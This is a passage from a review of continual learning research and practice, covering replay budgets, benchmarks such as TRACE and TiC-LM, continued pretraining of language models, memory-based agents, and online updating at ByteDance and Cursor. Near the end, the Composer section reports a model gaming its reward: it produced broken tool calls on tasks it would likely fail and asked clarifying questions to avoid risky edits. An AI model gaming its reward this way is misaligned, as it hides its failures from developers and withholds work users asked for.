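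Other researchers have recently tried to fit more into the same storage. *Salient Frequency-Aware Exemplar Compression for Resource-Constrained Online Continual Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2025) adapts JPEG compression to keep the details that matter for training. *CRAM* (2025) stores video in a form 256 times smaller than ordinary frames. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) replaces stored examples with a small learned summary, which clearly beat replay when storage was limited to 1–5% of the data. That result covers only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network.

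Even with enough storage, a fixed replay budget leaves fewer steps for each earlier domain as the number of domains grows. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a language model in five stages, with 7 replay steps per stage divided among all the earlier domains. In total, logic got 16 replay steps, mathematics 7, code 4 and safety 1. Every version of replay with this budget finished 0.9 to 2 points below a model that trained on the domains in sequence and then had one recovery stage at the end. When each earlier domain got a fixed amount of replay instead, the best version finished 0.8 points above the model with the recovery stage, but it needed 174 training steps rather than 139.

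## Experiments on large pretrained models

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs so much that developers have good reason to update an existing one instead. Researchers study such updates in two main ways. Some train a finished model on a sequence of named tasks, such as summarising meetings and then completing computer code. Others continue the model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The new text may be a whole corpus or one month's crawl of the web, and has no task labels. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe the difference as a shift from labelled tasks to streams of text. Language models appear to forget very different amounts under the two approaches.

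### Training on a sequence of named tasks

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of eight datasets for models that already follow instructions. The tasks include classifying opinions in Chinese posts, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, solving arithmetic problems and simplifying German-language news. Each dataset has 5,000 training examples, and the model finishes training on one task before starting the next.

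In TRACE, the model writes its answers as text, so it doesn't need a separate head for each task. It doesn't receive a task label either, but *SAE-FD* (2026), which also tests on TRACE, puts a task-specific instruction in every prompt. A German news article is also easy to tell from a Python program. The prompt therefore gives the model most of the information a task label would, which makes TRACE closer to task-incremental learning. Experimenters choose the order of the tasks. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses two orders, one ending with German news and the other with science questions.

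The table shows the average score in percent after training on all eight tasks, with backward transfer in brackets. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Replay used 10% of the earlier data and some general instruction-following examples.

| Model | Replay | Fine-tuning all weights | No training, six examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
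| Llama 2 7B Chat | 55.5 (+2.6) | 48.7 (−8.3) | 38.9 | 12.7 (−45.7) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 56.6 (+0.4) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 41.9 | 28.0 (−36.5) |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.3 (+0.2) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 42.2 | 33.4 (−23.7) |
| Vicuna 13B | 56.9 (+0.6) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 46.9 | 31.6 (−28.4) |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 51.7 (+1.1) | 43.4 (−15.4) | 44.6 | 43.8 (−9.0) |

Replay beat fine-tuning by 5 to 8 points on every model. LoRA did worse than no training, though only slightly on Baichuan 2. Freezing the original weights evidently doesn't protect new skills if every task trains the same added matrices. TRACE also slightly understates the losses, because it divides backward transfer by eight, the number of tasks, while the standard formula divides by seven. Dividing by seven would change −8.3 to −9.5.

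Training also damaged abilities outside the eight tasks. The larger Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 28.8% to 2%. Some of this drop may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. The answers in TRACE's arithmetic tasks give only the final number, so the model may have learned to skip the working that GSM8K problems need. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training examples with written reasoning helped to preserve such abilities. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others in which part of the measured forgetting was recoverable. However, the smaller Llama model's score on a multilingual question set rose from 23.5 to 33.2.

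### Continuing pretraining on a new corpus

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), the new data came in far larger amounts. The researchers trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English collection from 2020. They then continued training on one of two datasets:

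- SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources (300 billion tokens), which they call a weak shift
- German web text (200 billion tokens), a stronger shift, which they tested only on the smaller model

They compared the results with retraining from scratch on the old and new data together.

#### The learning rate

The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of pretraining and then lower it gradually, so pretraining ends at a low rate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that raising the rate again for the new data, then lowering it as before, helped the model learn that data but made it forget more of the old data. After training on German, the smaller model had a loss of 1.11 on German and 3.56 on the Pile. With a constant rate, it learned German less well (1.21) but forgot less of the Pile (3.22).

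Raising the learning rate can increase a model's loss even when the data stay the same. When the model continued training on the Pile, its Pile loss temporarily rose by as much as 0.1, compared with a rise of about 0.35 when it trained on SlimPajama instead. Some of the apparent forgetting caused by new data therefore comes from the training schedule.

The usual schedule also requires knowing in advance how much data will arrive. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an alternative that raises the learning rate once, lowers it to a moderate level and holds it there. The developer lowers it further only to finish a model for release, and starts the next update from a copy saved before that final decrease. This did about as well as repeating the usual schedule on three successive portions of SlimPajama. The method removes one reason for needing boundaries, but all three portions came from the same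 distribution, so the test doesn't show how well it works when the distribution changes.

#### Replay and retraining

Each replayed token replaced a new one, so replay required no extra compute. The table shows the smaller model's final loss, where lower is better. Its loss on the Pile before either update was 2.17.

| Share of replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
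|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retraining on everything | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Replay of 1% removed two-thirds of the forgetting caused by SlimPajama and about half of that caused by German, with almost no effect on how well the model learned the new data. With 5% replay for SlimPajama or 25% for German, the average loss on old and new data was about the same as after retraining. If the developer already had the first model, the update needed 50% as many tokens as retraining for SlimPajama and 40% as many for German.

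The larger model with 5% replay also nearly matched retraining, with an average loss of 1.89 against 1.87 and an average benchmark score of 47.7% against 48.0%. The gap was much larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects, where the updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Guessing would give 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training data for this test. They ran each experiment only once.

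Model size made little difference to forgetting. Without replay, Pile loss rose by 0.23 in the larger model and 0.27 in the smaller one. Hou and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments by Luo and others in which forgetting grew with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

### The same data as a mixture or one domain at a time

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of the setup directly in one of their experiments. SlimPajama contains seven domains. About 52% of their training set came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 27% from C4, another collection of web text. The rest was code from GitHub, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

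The main experiments trained the model on a mixture of all seven domains throughout. The alternative trained it on the same data one domain at a time, from the largest to the smallest, raising and lowering the learning rate again for each. It also replayed earlier data, using a form of reservoir sampling that updated the buffer at each change of domain.

The results were poor despite the replay. Besides forgetting, the model had particular trouble learning each new domain. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers should update a general-purpose model on a mixture of domains if they can. They consider training on one domain at a time unnecessarily difficult.

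Neither version gave the model a task label at test time, so the experiment tests the effect of task boundaries in the training data, not of task labels. Training on the mixture is data-incremental learning with a horizon of the whole new corpus, while training on the sequence is domain-incremental learning with a horizon of one domain. Dividing the corpus into tasks made the problem harder, and a benchmark built that way would have exaggerated the need for a special method.

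However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data order. The sequential version had seven rises in the learning rate instead of one, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that these caused part of the trouble. Training on the domains in sequence with a single rise and fall in the learning rate would separate the two effects. Ibrahim and colleagues also report only one order, which ended with Stack Exchange, the smallest domain at about 3% of the data.

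The lesson applies most clearly when the developer already has all the new data and can shuffle it. If a publisher licenses its books a year after the web data arrived, the developer cannot choose the order. Mixing the books with a large share of the earlier web data would at least bring the update closer to the mixture that worked.

### Monthly updates over eleven years

Web crawls arrive by date, and each one contains a mixture of domains. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) tested updating CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in time order on three image-text datasets. The learning rate rose and then fell during each update. One version of replay drew equally from every past period, while another drew less from older periods. With the same compute, the two versions' scores differed by at most about one point on two of the datasets.

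Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) applied a similar design to language models in *TiC-LM*, with about ten times as many updates. Their benchmark has 114 crawls from Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated it 113 times with equal amounts of data. In the larger runs, with 440 billion tokens in total, each update used about 3 billion tokens. They chose their settings using only the first ten crawls, so later data did not influence those choices.

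They tested every model on held-out pages from every month. The table shows how much each model's log-perplexity differs from that of a model retrained on all the months. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher.

| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.082 | −0.011 |
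| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, half of each update from the current month | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| The same replay, with lower peak learning rates over time | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Replay, equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Learning without forgetting did no better than fine-tuning, and elastic weight consolidation prevented only about a third of the loss on older months. Replay prevented nearly all of it. Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens, as *TiC-CLIP* recommended, led to poor performance on current data over so many updates, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the tokens were new.

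The number of updates also affected the best learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues had raised the learning rate to its original peak, but Li and colleagues got the best results on current data with a peak 30 times lower than in their initial pretraining. They attribute this to smaller, more frequent updates. A setting chosen for one very large corpus may therefore be wrong for monthly crawls.

#### The cost of retraining

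The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continual run. How much a developer saves by updating depends on how often they need a new model. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, so a developer who needed just one model in July 2024 would have saved no tokens by updating. With the extra tokens, the continual run produced a new model every month instead of one about every two years. When the continual runs were limited to 220 billion tokens in total, they also forgot more. The version with half new data scored 0.024 on older months, against −0.003 for retraining.

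#### Which knowledge benefits from old data

Li and colleagues also tested the models on dated questions, facts and software documentation. The scores below are for the period when each model was trained, again relative to retraining on all the data.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Replay, half new data | Replay, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy (older software) | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
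| Wikipedia facts that stayed the same | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| Wikipedia facts that changed | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Programming questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch (newer software) | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Replaying old data helped most with mathematics, which changes slowly and for which crawls from before 2016 were the most useful. It did the most harm with PyTorch, because much of the replayed text predated the software library's release in 2016. No single share of replay suited every subject, even though the subjects were mixed in the same crawls. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the share over time or replaying only the most useful old pages.

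Replay mattered less for Wikipedia facts than for whole web pages. Models often did best on a month's facts years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. Later crawls can repeat the same facts, so a model may retain a fact without retaining the page where it first appeared. No method beat retraining on every test.

### Updating released models

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six models already released by companies or research institutes, using educational web pages from crawls made between the end of each model's training data and June 2025. They added no replay, but only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest had been crawled before, so the new data already contained some of the old.

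The models then answered questions based on daily news. Five of the six improved on events after their original cutoff date, where the average score rose by 0.043 on a 0–1 scale. Five also improved on earlier events, where the average rose by 0.027. Across 13 general tests, no model's average changed by more than 0.01.

Many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after the update, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of true-or-false questions that changed in each direction for each model.

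| Model | Earlier events: gained | Earlier events: lost | Later events: gained | Later events: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

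On questions about earlier events, Llama 3.1 8B went from right to wrong on 8.5% and from wrong to right on 8.2%, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. Losses were smaller on most of the multiple-choice tests. The results are good evidence against a catastrophic loss, but not against the loss of particular facts.

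These results are weaker evidence that the models learned specific news. Five of the six models still improved on events that happened after the last training data, and the average improvement across all six was 0.028. Öncel and colleagues use this to rule out memorised articles as the explanation. But the models can't have read about those events, so part of the improvement must come from something other than learning the news, such as better background knowledge or more skill with that kind of question.

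The low level of forgetting seems to conflict with TiC-LM, where fine-tuning caused a lot of forgetting. One likely reason is that Öncel and colleagues made a single update, while Li and colleagues made 113. The tests also differed, and TiC-LM found the most forgetting on old web pages and much less on Wikipedia facts, which are closer to the news questions. Repeated pages alone can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also kept repeats across months, removing duplicates only within each month.

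Two findings could help developers make such updates with less compute. Training on six billion tokens of the best pages worked about as well as training on 40 billion of somewhat lower quality, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. Öncel and colleagues suggest short, regular updates, but didn't test a series of them. LoRA worked as well as training all the weights if the added matrices were large enough, but it didn't in TRACE, where the model had to keep eight very different skills. The best learning rates for acquiring new facts and for preserving general abilities differed by about a factor of ten, so the developer still has to choose which to prioritize.

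### Why a task is hard to define for a language model

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so researchers can't tell which parts of a new crawl a released model has already seen. Öncel and colleagues could separate the data only by date, which doesn't exclude old text that appears again in new crawls. Korte and colleagues point out that any measurement of forgetting therefore depends on an unknown starting point. Publishing the data wouldn't supply natural tasks either, because developers normally shuffle it.

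Researchers can also treat each stage of training as a task, but stages can differ in more than their data. In continued pretraining, the text changes but the objective is still to predict the next token. Preference training, which usually comes later, also changes the objective, teaching the model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. If the model then gets worse at mathematics, the cause could be the new data or the new objective. Korte and colleagues therefore warn against attributing such a loss to a change of task alone. Separating the causes would require one experiment that changes the data under the same objective and another that changes the objective on the same data.

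The effect of a later training stage can also vary between models. Öncel and colleagues further trained two of their updated models. The gains from new data remained after instruction training, but preference training partly erased them in Llama 3.1 8B and increased them in OLMo 2 7B.

Even when the objective stays the same, a task can be 5,000 examples, as in TRACE, or 300 billion tokens, as in Ibrahim et al. A "temporal shift" can cover a month or a decade. A recommendation such as 5% replay therefore makes sense only with a description of the old data, the new data and the size of the update.

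### Learning with fixed weights

A language model can also use new information without changing its weights. Text in its context, the input it can read at one time, influences its answers, and researchers call this in-context learning. The six examples in the TRACE prompts worked this way. A system can save notes or past conversations and put them into the context later. If θ stands for the weights and h for the saved text, the model's answer comes from

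p(y | x, h; θ)

Learning changes h but not θ, so new experience can't overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Deleting a note also removes its direct effect, which is much harder to do with something stored in the weights. Task labels are unnecessary because the model can identify the relevant notes from the question.

Such a system can still forget. A summary may leave out a detail, a search may miss the right note, or an outdated note may keep misleading the model. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that no context can hold an unlimited number of documents or notes. It suggests combining notes and retrieval with occasional training that moves the notes' contents into the weights. It also argues that size and pretraining have already made interference between tasks much less serious, and that language models' greater weakness is in using earlier learning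 to master a new field quickly.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, released June 2026) measures whether systems of this kind improve with experience in six areas: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Domain experts checked that each was realistic and offered something to learn.

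In this benchmark, a "task" is a sequence of related problems called instances. In the database task, for example, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it moves through the questions.

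Halfway through, the database's tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the system learned is now wrong. Each version of the database, called a variant, is closer to a task in TRACE. But the system has to notice the change for itself, which makes the setup similar to data-incremental learning, except that the tested systems store what they learn as text.

#### Reward and gain

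A strong model might do well without learning anything from earlier instances. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, with and without access to its past experience, and calculate

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The benchmark also reports a normalised reward, which uses GPT-5.4 without experience as the starting point for every system. A system that performs badly without experience can therefore have a high gain but a low normalised reward.

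The table shows the results for three of the models, in percent, averaged over the six tasks. Plain context means keeping the whole history in the context, or as much of it as fits. The notepad system has the model maintain its own notes, Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a list of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise their history as it grows.

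| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
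| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain context | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.30 |

Plain context had the highest reward with Sonnet and GPT-5.4, and ACE cost more than three times as much for less than half the gain. However, Mem0 had the same gain as plain context with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The uncertainty is also large, at plus or minus 9.1 points for plain context with GPT-5.4. The notepad's disadvantage with Sonnet is much clearer, since it lost almost 19 points of reward.

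The short sequences probably favour plain context. Each task has only tens of instances, so a model can keep much of its history without choosing what matters. Over months of use the history would no longer fit, and the system would have to select from it or summarise it. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that the sequences are shorter than those in many real deployments, and they didn't test any method that updates the weights.

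Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Some of the rest is unattainable, at least in the radio monitoring task. A system has to map the channels in use from 90 successive scans, and the scoring counts all 13 channels from the start, although most don't become active until later. But this can't explain why the best system, which clearly improved in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, hardly improved in the disease studies, software engineering or poker. Systems often kept an early wrong belief after feedback had contradicted it.

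Asawa and colleagues also used the switches between variants to divide the gain into two parts. Gain on the first instance of a new variant shows whether earlier knowledge carries over, while gain on later instances shows how well the system adapts. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no gain on first instances. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well. Like measures of forgetting, this calculation requires knowing where the variants change, although the systems being tested don't need that information.

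#### Updating an agent's instructions

A developer can also improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or the code around the model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares three automatic methods for doing this, all using GPT-5.5 with fixed weights. Each method improved an agent on a first set of difficult computer tasks, and the researchers then ran it again after adding new tasks to the set.

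| Method | First set, after first round | Both sets, before second round | Both sets, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA (rewrites the prompt) | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness (rewrites the code) | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL (rejects changes that break old tasks) | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's first round raised the agent's score on the tasks it used, but the agent then scored slightly below the original on the combined set. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons specific to particular tasks. Meta Harness's improvements carried over well to the new tasks, but its score fell in the second round. RELAI-VCL did best at every stage, though the researchers work for the company that makes it. The percentages are consistent with a combined set of only 22 tasks, each attempted twice. If so, the result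 of a single attempt changes the score by 2.3 points.

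## What published studies assume and what deployed systems do

Researchers decide where a benchmark's tasks begin, what the learner may store and how long it may train. The operator of a deployed system has less choice. New data arrive when customers click or machines break down, and a task label exists only if another part of the system records one.

### What 77 papers limited

Verwimp and colleagues examined how recent papers treat storage and computing. They searched the titles at four conferences (ECCV and NeurIPS in 2022, CVPR and ICML in 2023) for "incremental", "continual", "forgetting", "lifelong" and "catastrophic". They removed papers on other subjects and randomly picked up to 20 from each conference, for a total of 77. They had tested the keywords on a collection of known continual learning papers, and the keywords matched 96% of the titles.

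All but three of the 77 papers limited how many training examples a method could store, and most of the methods stored none. The three exceptions were a paper on reinforcement learning, one on document retrieval and the study of computing budgets by Prabhu and colleagues. More than half of the papers didn't mention how much computing their methods used, and the survey lists only five that limited or minimised it.

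Most applications have the opposite priorities. The survey discusses five problems that call for continual learning: correcting a model's mistakes, personalising it, training it on a small device, retraining it faster, and reinforcement learning. Only the small device inherently has a tight storage limit. In a data centre, storage costs very little compared with training.

The survey didn't count how many papers used each setup, and there doesn't seem to be a newer survey that does. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* describes task-incremental and class-incremental learning as the most widely used settings, but gives no figures. The recent review by Korte and colleagues covers 14 benchmarks, not the papers that use them.

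The titles in the survey's appendix give a rough indication of which setups the papers use. At least 15 of the 77 mention class-incremental learning, while very few mention task-incremental, domain-incremental or task-free learning. This is weak evidence, because most titles don't name a setup and a paper can test several. About half of the papers also come from computer-vision conferences, where adding new classes is a natural problem to study. Still, the titles suggest that by 2023 the usual alternative to task-incremental learning was class-incremental learning, in which the data also arrive in separate blocks.

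### Problems that don't divide into classes

Mitchell and co-authors argue in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, a 2025 position paper, that this change doesn't go far enough. They describe the dominant setup as a classification dataset split into tasks with different classes, where the learner sees only the current task's data. Researchers like this setup because it is simple and easy to reproduce. They have tested many methods only on it, so those methods may be overfitted to it.

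One of the paper's examples is a system that recognises facial expressions from 12 facial muscle regions, each either active or inactive. The replay method iCaRL gives every class equal space in its buffer and chooses images whose average is close to the class average. But a face in this system has no single class, because several regions can be active at once. If every combination of active regions counted as a class, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 classes. With 32 regions there would be about 4.3 billion, far more than the number of images.

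Another example is a robot arm that must move along the surface of a sphere to avoid a collision. Elastic weight consolidation keeps important weights close to their old values, but a small change in the weights can still move the arm off the surface.

Distillation is hard to tune for the robot that pushes boxes with shifting contents. A strong distillation penalty preserves the robot's old behaviour, including behaviour it learned from too few examples and should now improve, while a weak penalty lets it forget how to push boxes whose weight distributions have become rare. The robot would need different penalty strengths for different kinds of box.

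These are thought experiments, so they show how methods could fail but not how often they do. They support a broader conclusion than the case against task labels, because removing the label from an image classification test would make the test harder but wouldn't reveal any of these three problems. A data-incremental definition is more general because it requires only inputs and correct answers, which could be positions or forces as well as classes.

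The paper also recommends checking whether a method's results depend on the order of the data when that order carries no useful information. In a deployed system, some of the order usually carries information. A pump's readings from last week are better evidence of its present condition than readings from five years ago, while the order in which two unrelated customers signed up probably carries no useful information.

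### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Factories often introduce new products while continuing to make old ones. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied this situation using Bosch maintenance data that covered 25 product configurations over five years, or about one new configuration every ten weeks. The model had to learn from each new configuration without getting worse on earlier ones still in use. The machines produce so much sensor data that it is often infeasible to store all of it and retrain repeatedly.

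The study compared continual learning methods with fine-tuning, online learning, domain adaptation (adjusting a model from one setting to suit another) and a separate model for each configuration. The continual learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines.

Feuerriegel calls the problem domain-incremental, which normally means that the model receives no task label when it makes a prediction. But a system with a separate model for each configuration needs a way to select the right one. Factory operators usually know what they are making, so the label is probably available, or at least easy to obtain. If so, the researchers chose the domain-incremental setup, and a task-incremental system would also be possible.

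Separate models can't forget, so if they had the right labels, they probably did worse than the shared model because they had too few examples. Failures are rare, and a new configuration starts with none, while a shared model can learn from failures on other configurations. If so, the study is good evidence for sharing knowledge between configurations, but weaker evidence of how well a model works without labels. A shared model that also receives the configuration might do better still.

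The 40% reduction is for the baselines as a group, so it doesn't show how much worse the separate models performed. The approach also combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that hold up under unfavourable conditions, and this may account for part of the reduction. The abstract doesn't list retraining from scratch among the baselines. Even if a factory couldn't retrain every month, a single model retrained at the end would show how much accuracy was lost by using continual updates instead.

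A product configuration is also only one source of change. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros, 2025) notes that models often have trouble distinguishing faults from the effects of variable loads and other operating conditions. All of these can change while a machine's configuration stays the same. A benchmark that treats each industrial component as one task, such as *InCLAD* (2026), therefore tests adaptation to new components but may miss gradual change in an old one.

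### Products that update within hours

Some companies have described systems that update one model from a continuing stream of user behaviour. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a recommendation system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Two other accounts cover models used in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding requests.

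| | Monolith | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used for updates | clicks, likes and other user actions | accepted and rejected suggestions | users' responses to the agent's work |
| Time between updates | about a minute for some parameters, a day for others | 1.5 to 2 hours | about 5 hours |
| Main safeguard described | daily backup copies | a reward that discourages unwanted suggestions | tests before every release |
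| Reported gain | 14–18% higher AUC on an advertising model | 28% higher acceptance rate, with 21% fewer suggestions | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies |
| Compared with | batch training | the previous model | another version in a live A/B test |

None of these systems needs its data stream divided into tasks, so they are close to data-incremental learning. The measure for Monolith is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as an advert that a user clicked, above a randomly chosen negative one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

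#### How Monolith stays up to date

Monolith has two kinds of parameters. Each user, video or other item has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a shared network combines these embeddings to predict what the user will do. One set of servers trains the model while another answers users. Every minute or so, the system sends the second set the embeddings that have changed. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute and each is 4 kB, the system sends about 400 MB instead of the whole model, which is several terabytes. The shared network changes more slowly, so the system copies it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

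User actions can arrive late. Someone may see a product on Monday and buy it on Thursday, so the system records what it showed and matches that record with the purchase later. Even if the model updates every minute, some of its labels may therefore arrive days late.

Most recommendations get no positive response, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the negative examples and corrects its predictions afterwards. If training keeps a fraction r of the negatives, the odds of a positive response look 1/r times too high. The correction is

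corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + log r

With r = 0.1, a predicted 50% chance of a click becomes about 9%.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of frequent updates on a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into equal slices. The model predicted the clicks in each slice before training on it. They compared this with batch training alone.

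| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC with batch training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every hour gained 0.34 percentage points, and updating twice as often added only another 0.02. The improvement was much larger in the live test on an advertising model, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. The batch model in that test may have been more out of date, or its adverts may have changed faster. The live result shows that fresh data mattered, but it is hard to say how much of the gain daily retraining would have achieved, because we don't know how often the batch model was retrained.

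Neither test measured how much the model forgot. This matters less for a recommender than for most systems, because a recommender needs to predict what users want now. Liu and colleagues build some forgetting into their system by deleting the embeddings of users and videos that have been inactive for a set period, since these embeddings take up memory and rarely affect a prediction.

ByteDance also found that it could back up its training servers less often than expected. It backs them up once a day, so a server that fails loses up to a day of learning. In the paper's example, 1,000 servers hold the data of 15 million daily users, and each server has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One server then fails about every ten days and loses a day's feedback from 15,000 users. The company found that this caused almost no loss in quality.

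#### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor had a different reason to update often. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Cursor published its account in September 2025, and each suggestion that a user accepted or rejected could serve as feedback. The company trained the model with a policy gradient method, which makes actions with high rewards more likely. The standard form of this method needs examples from the current version of the model, so after each update the company has to release the new version to collect suitable data.

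In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. With the reported 21% fewer suggestions and 28% higher acceptance rate, the number accepted would be 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times the old number. For example, if users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79. The acceptance rate therefore rose almost entirely because the system showed fewer unwanted suggestions.

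Cursor compared the new model with the previous one, so the result doesn't separate the effects of frequent updates and the new reward. Ordinary releases can also bring large gains. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new custom model for its Copilot assistant raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20%. The two companies started from different models, so the percentages don't show which approach is better. A fair test would update one copy of a model every two hours and another every few weeks, with the same reward and amount of computing.

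#### Checking a model before each release

Composer's updates use billions of tokens from interactions with the current version. Replay, which did very well in earlier experiments, doesn't easily fit this kind of training because stored interactions come from older versions. Instead, the company runs tests before releasing an update to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse, which protects only the abilities the tests measure.

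Training on live feedback also created two problems. Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the company originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these never received a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since part of the reward depended on the code it wrote. The company fixed this by changing the reward after monitoring showed that the editing rate had fallen.

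A standard forgetting score wouldn't identify the cause of either failure. The model's behaviour could get worse even if the data stayed the same and the model was still able to make the edit. A system that learns from its own users therefore needs checks on the feedback as well as tests of old abilities.

### Why companies still retrain from scratch

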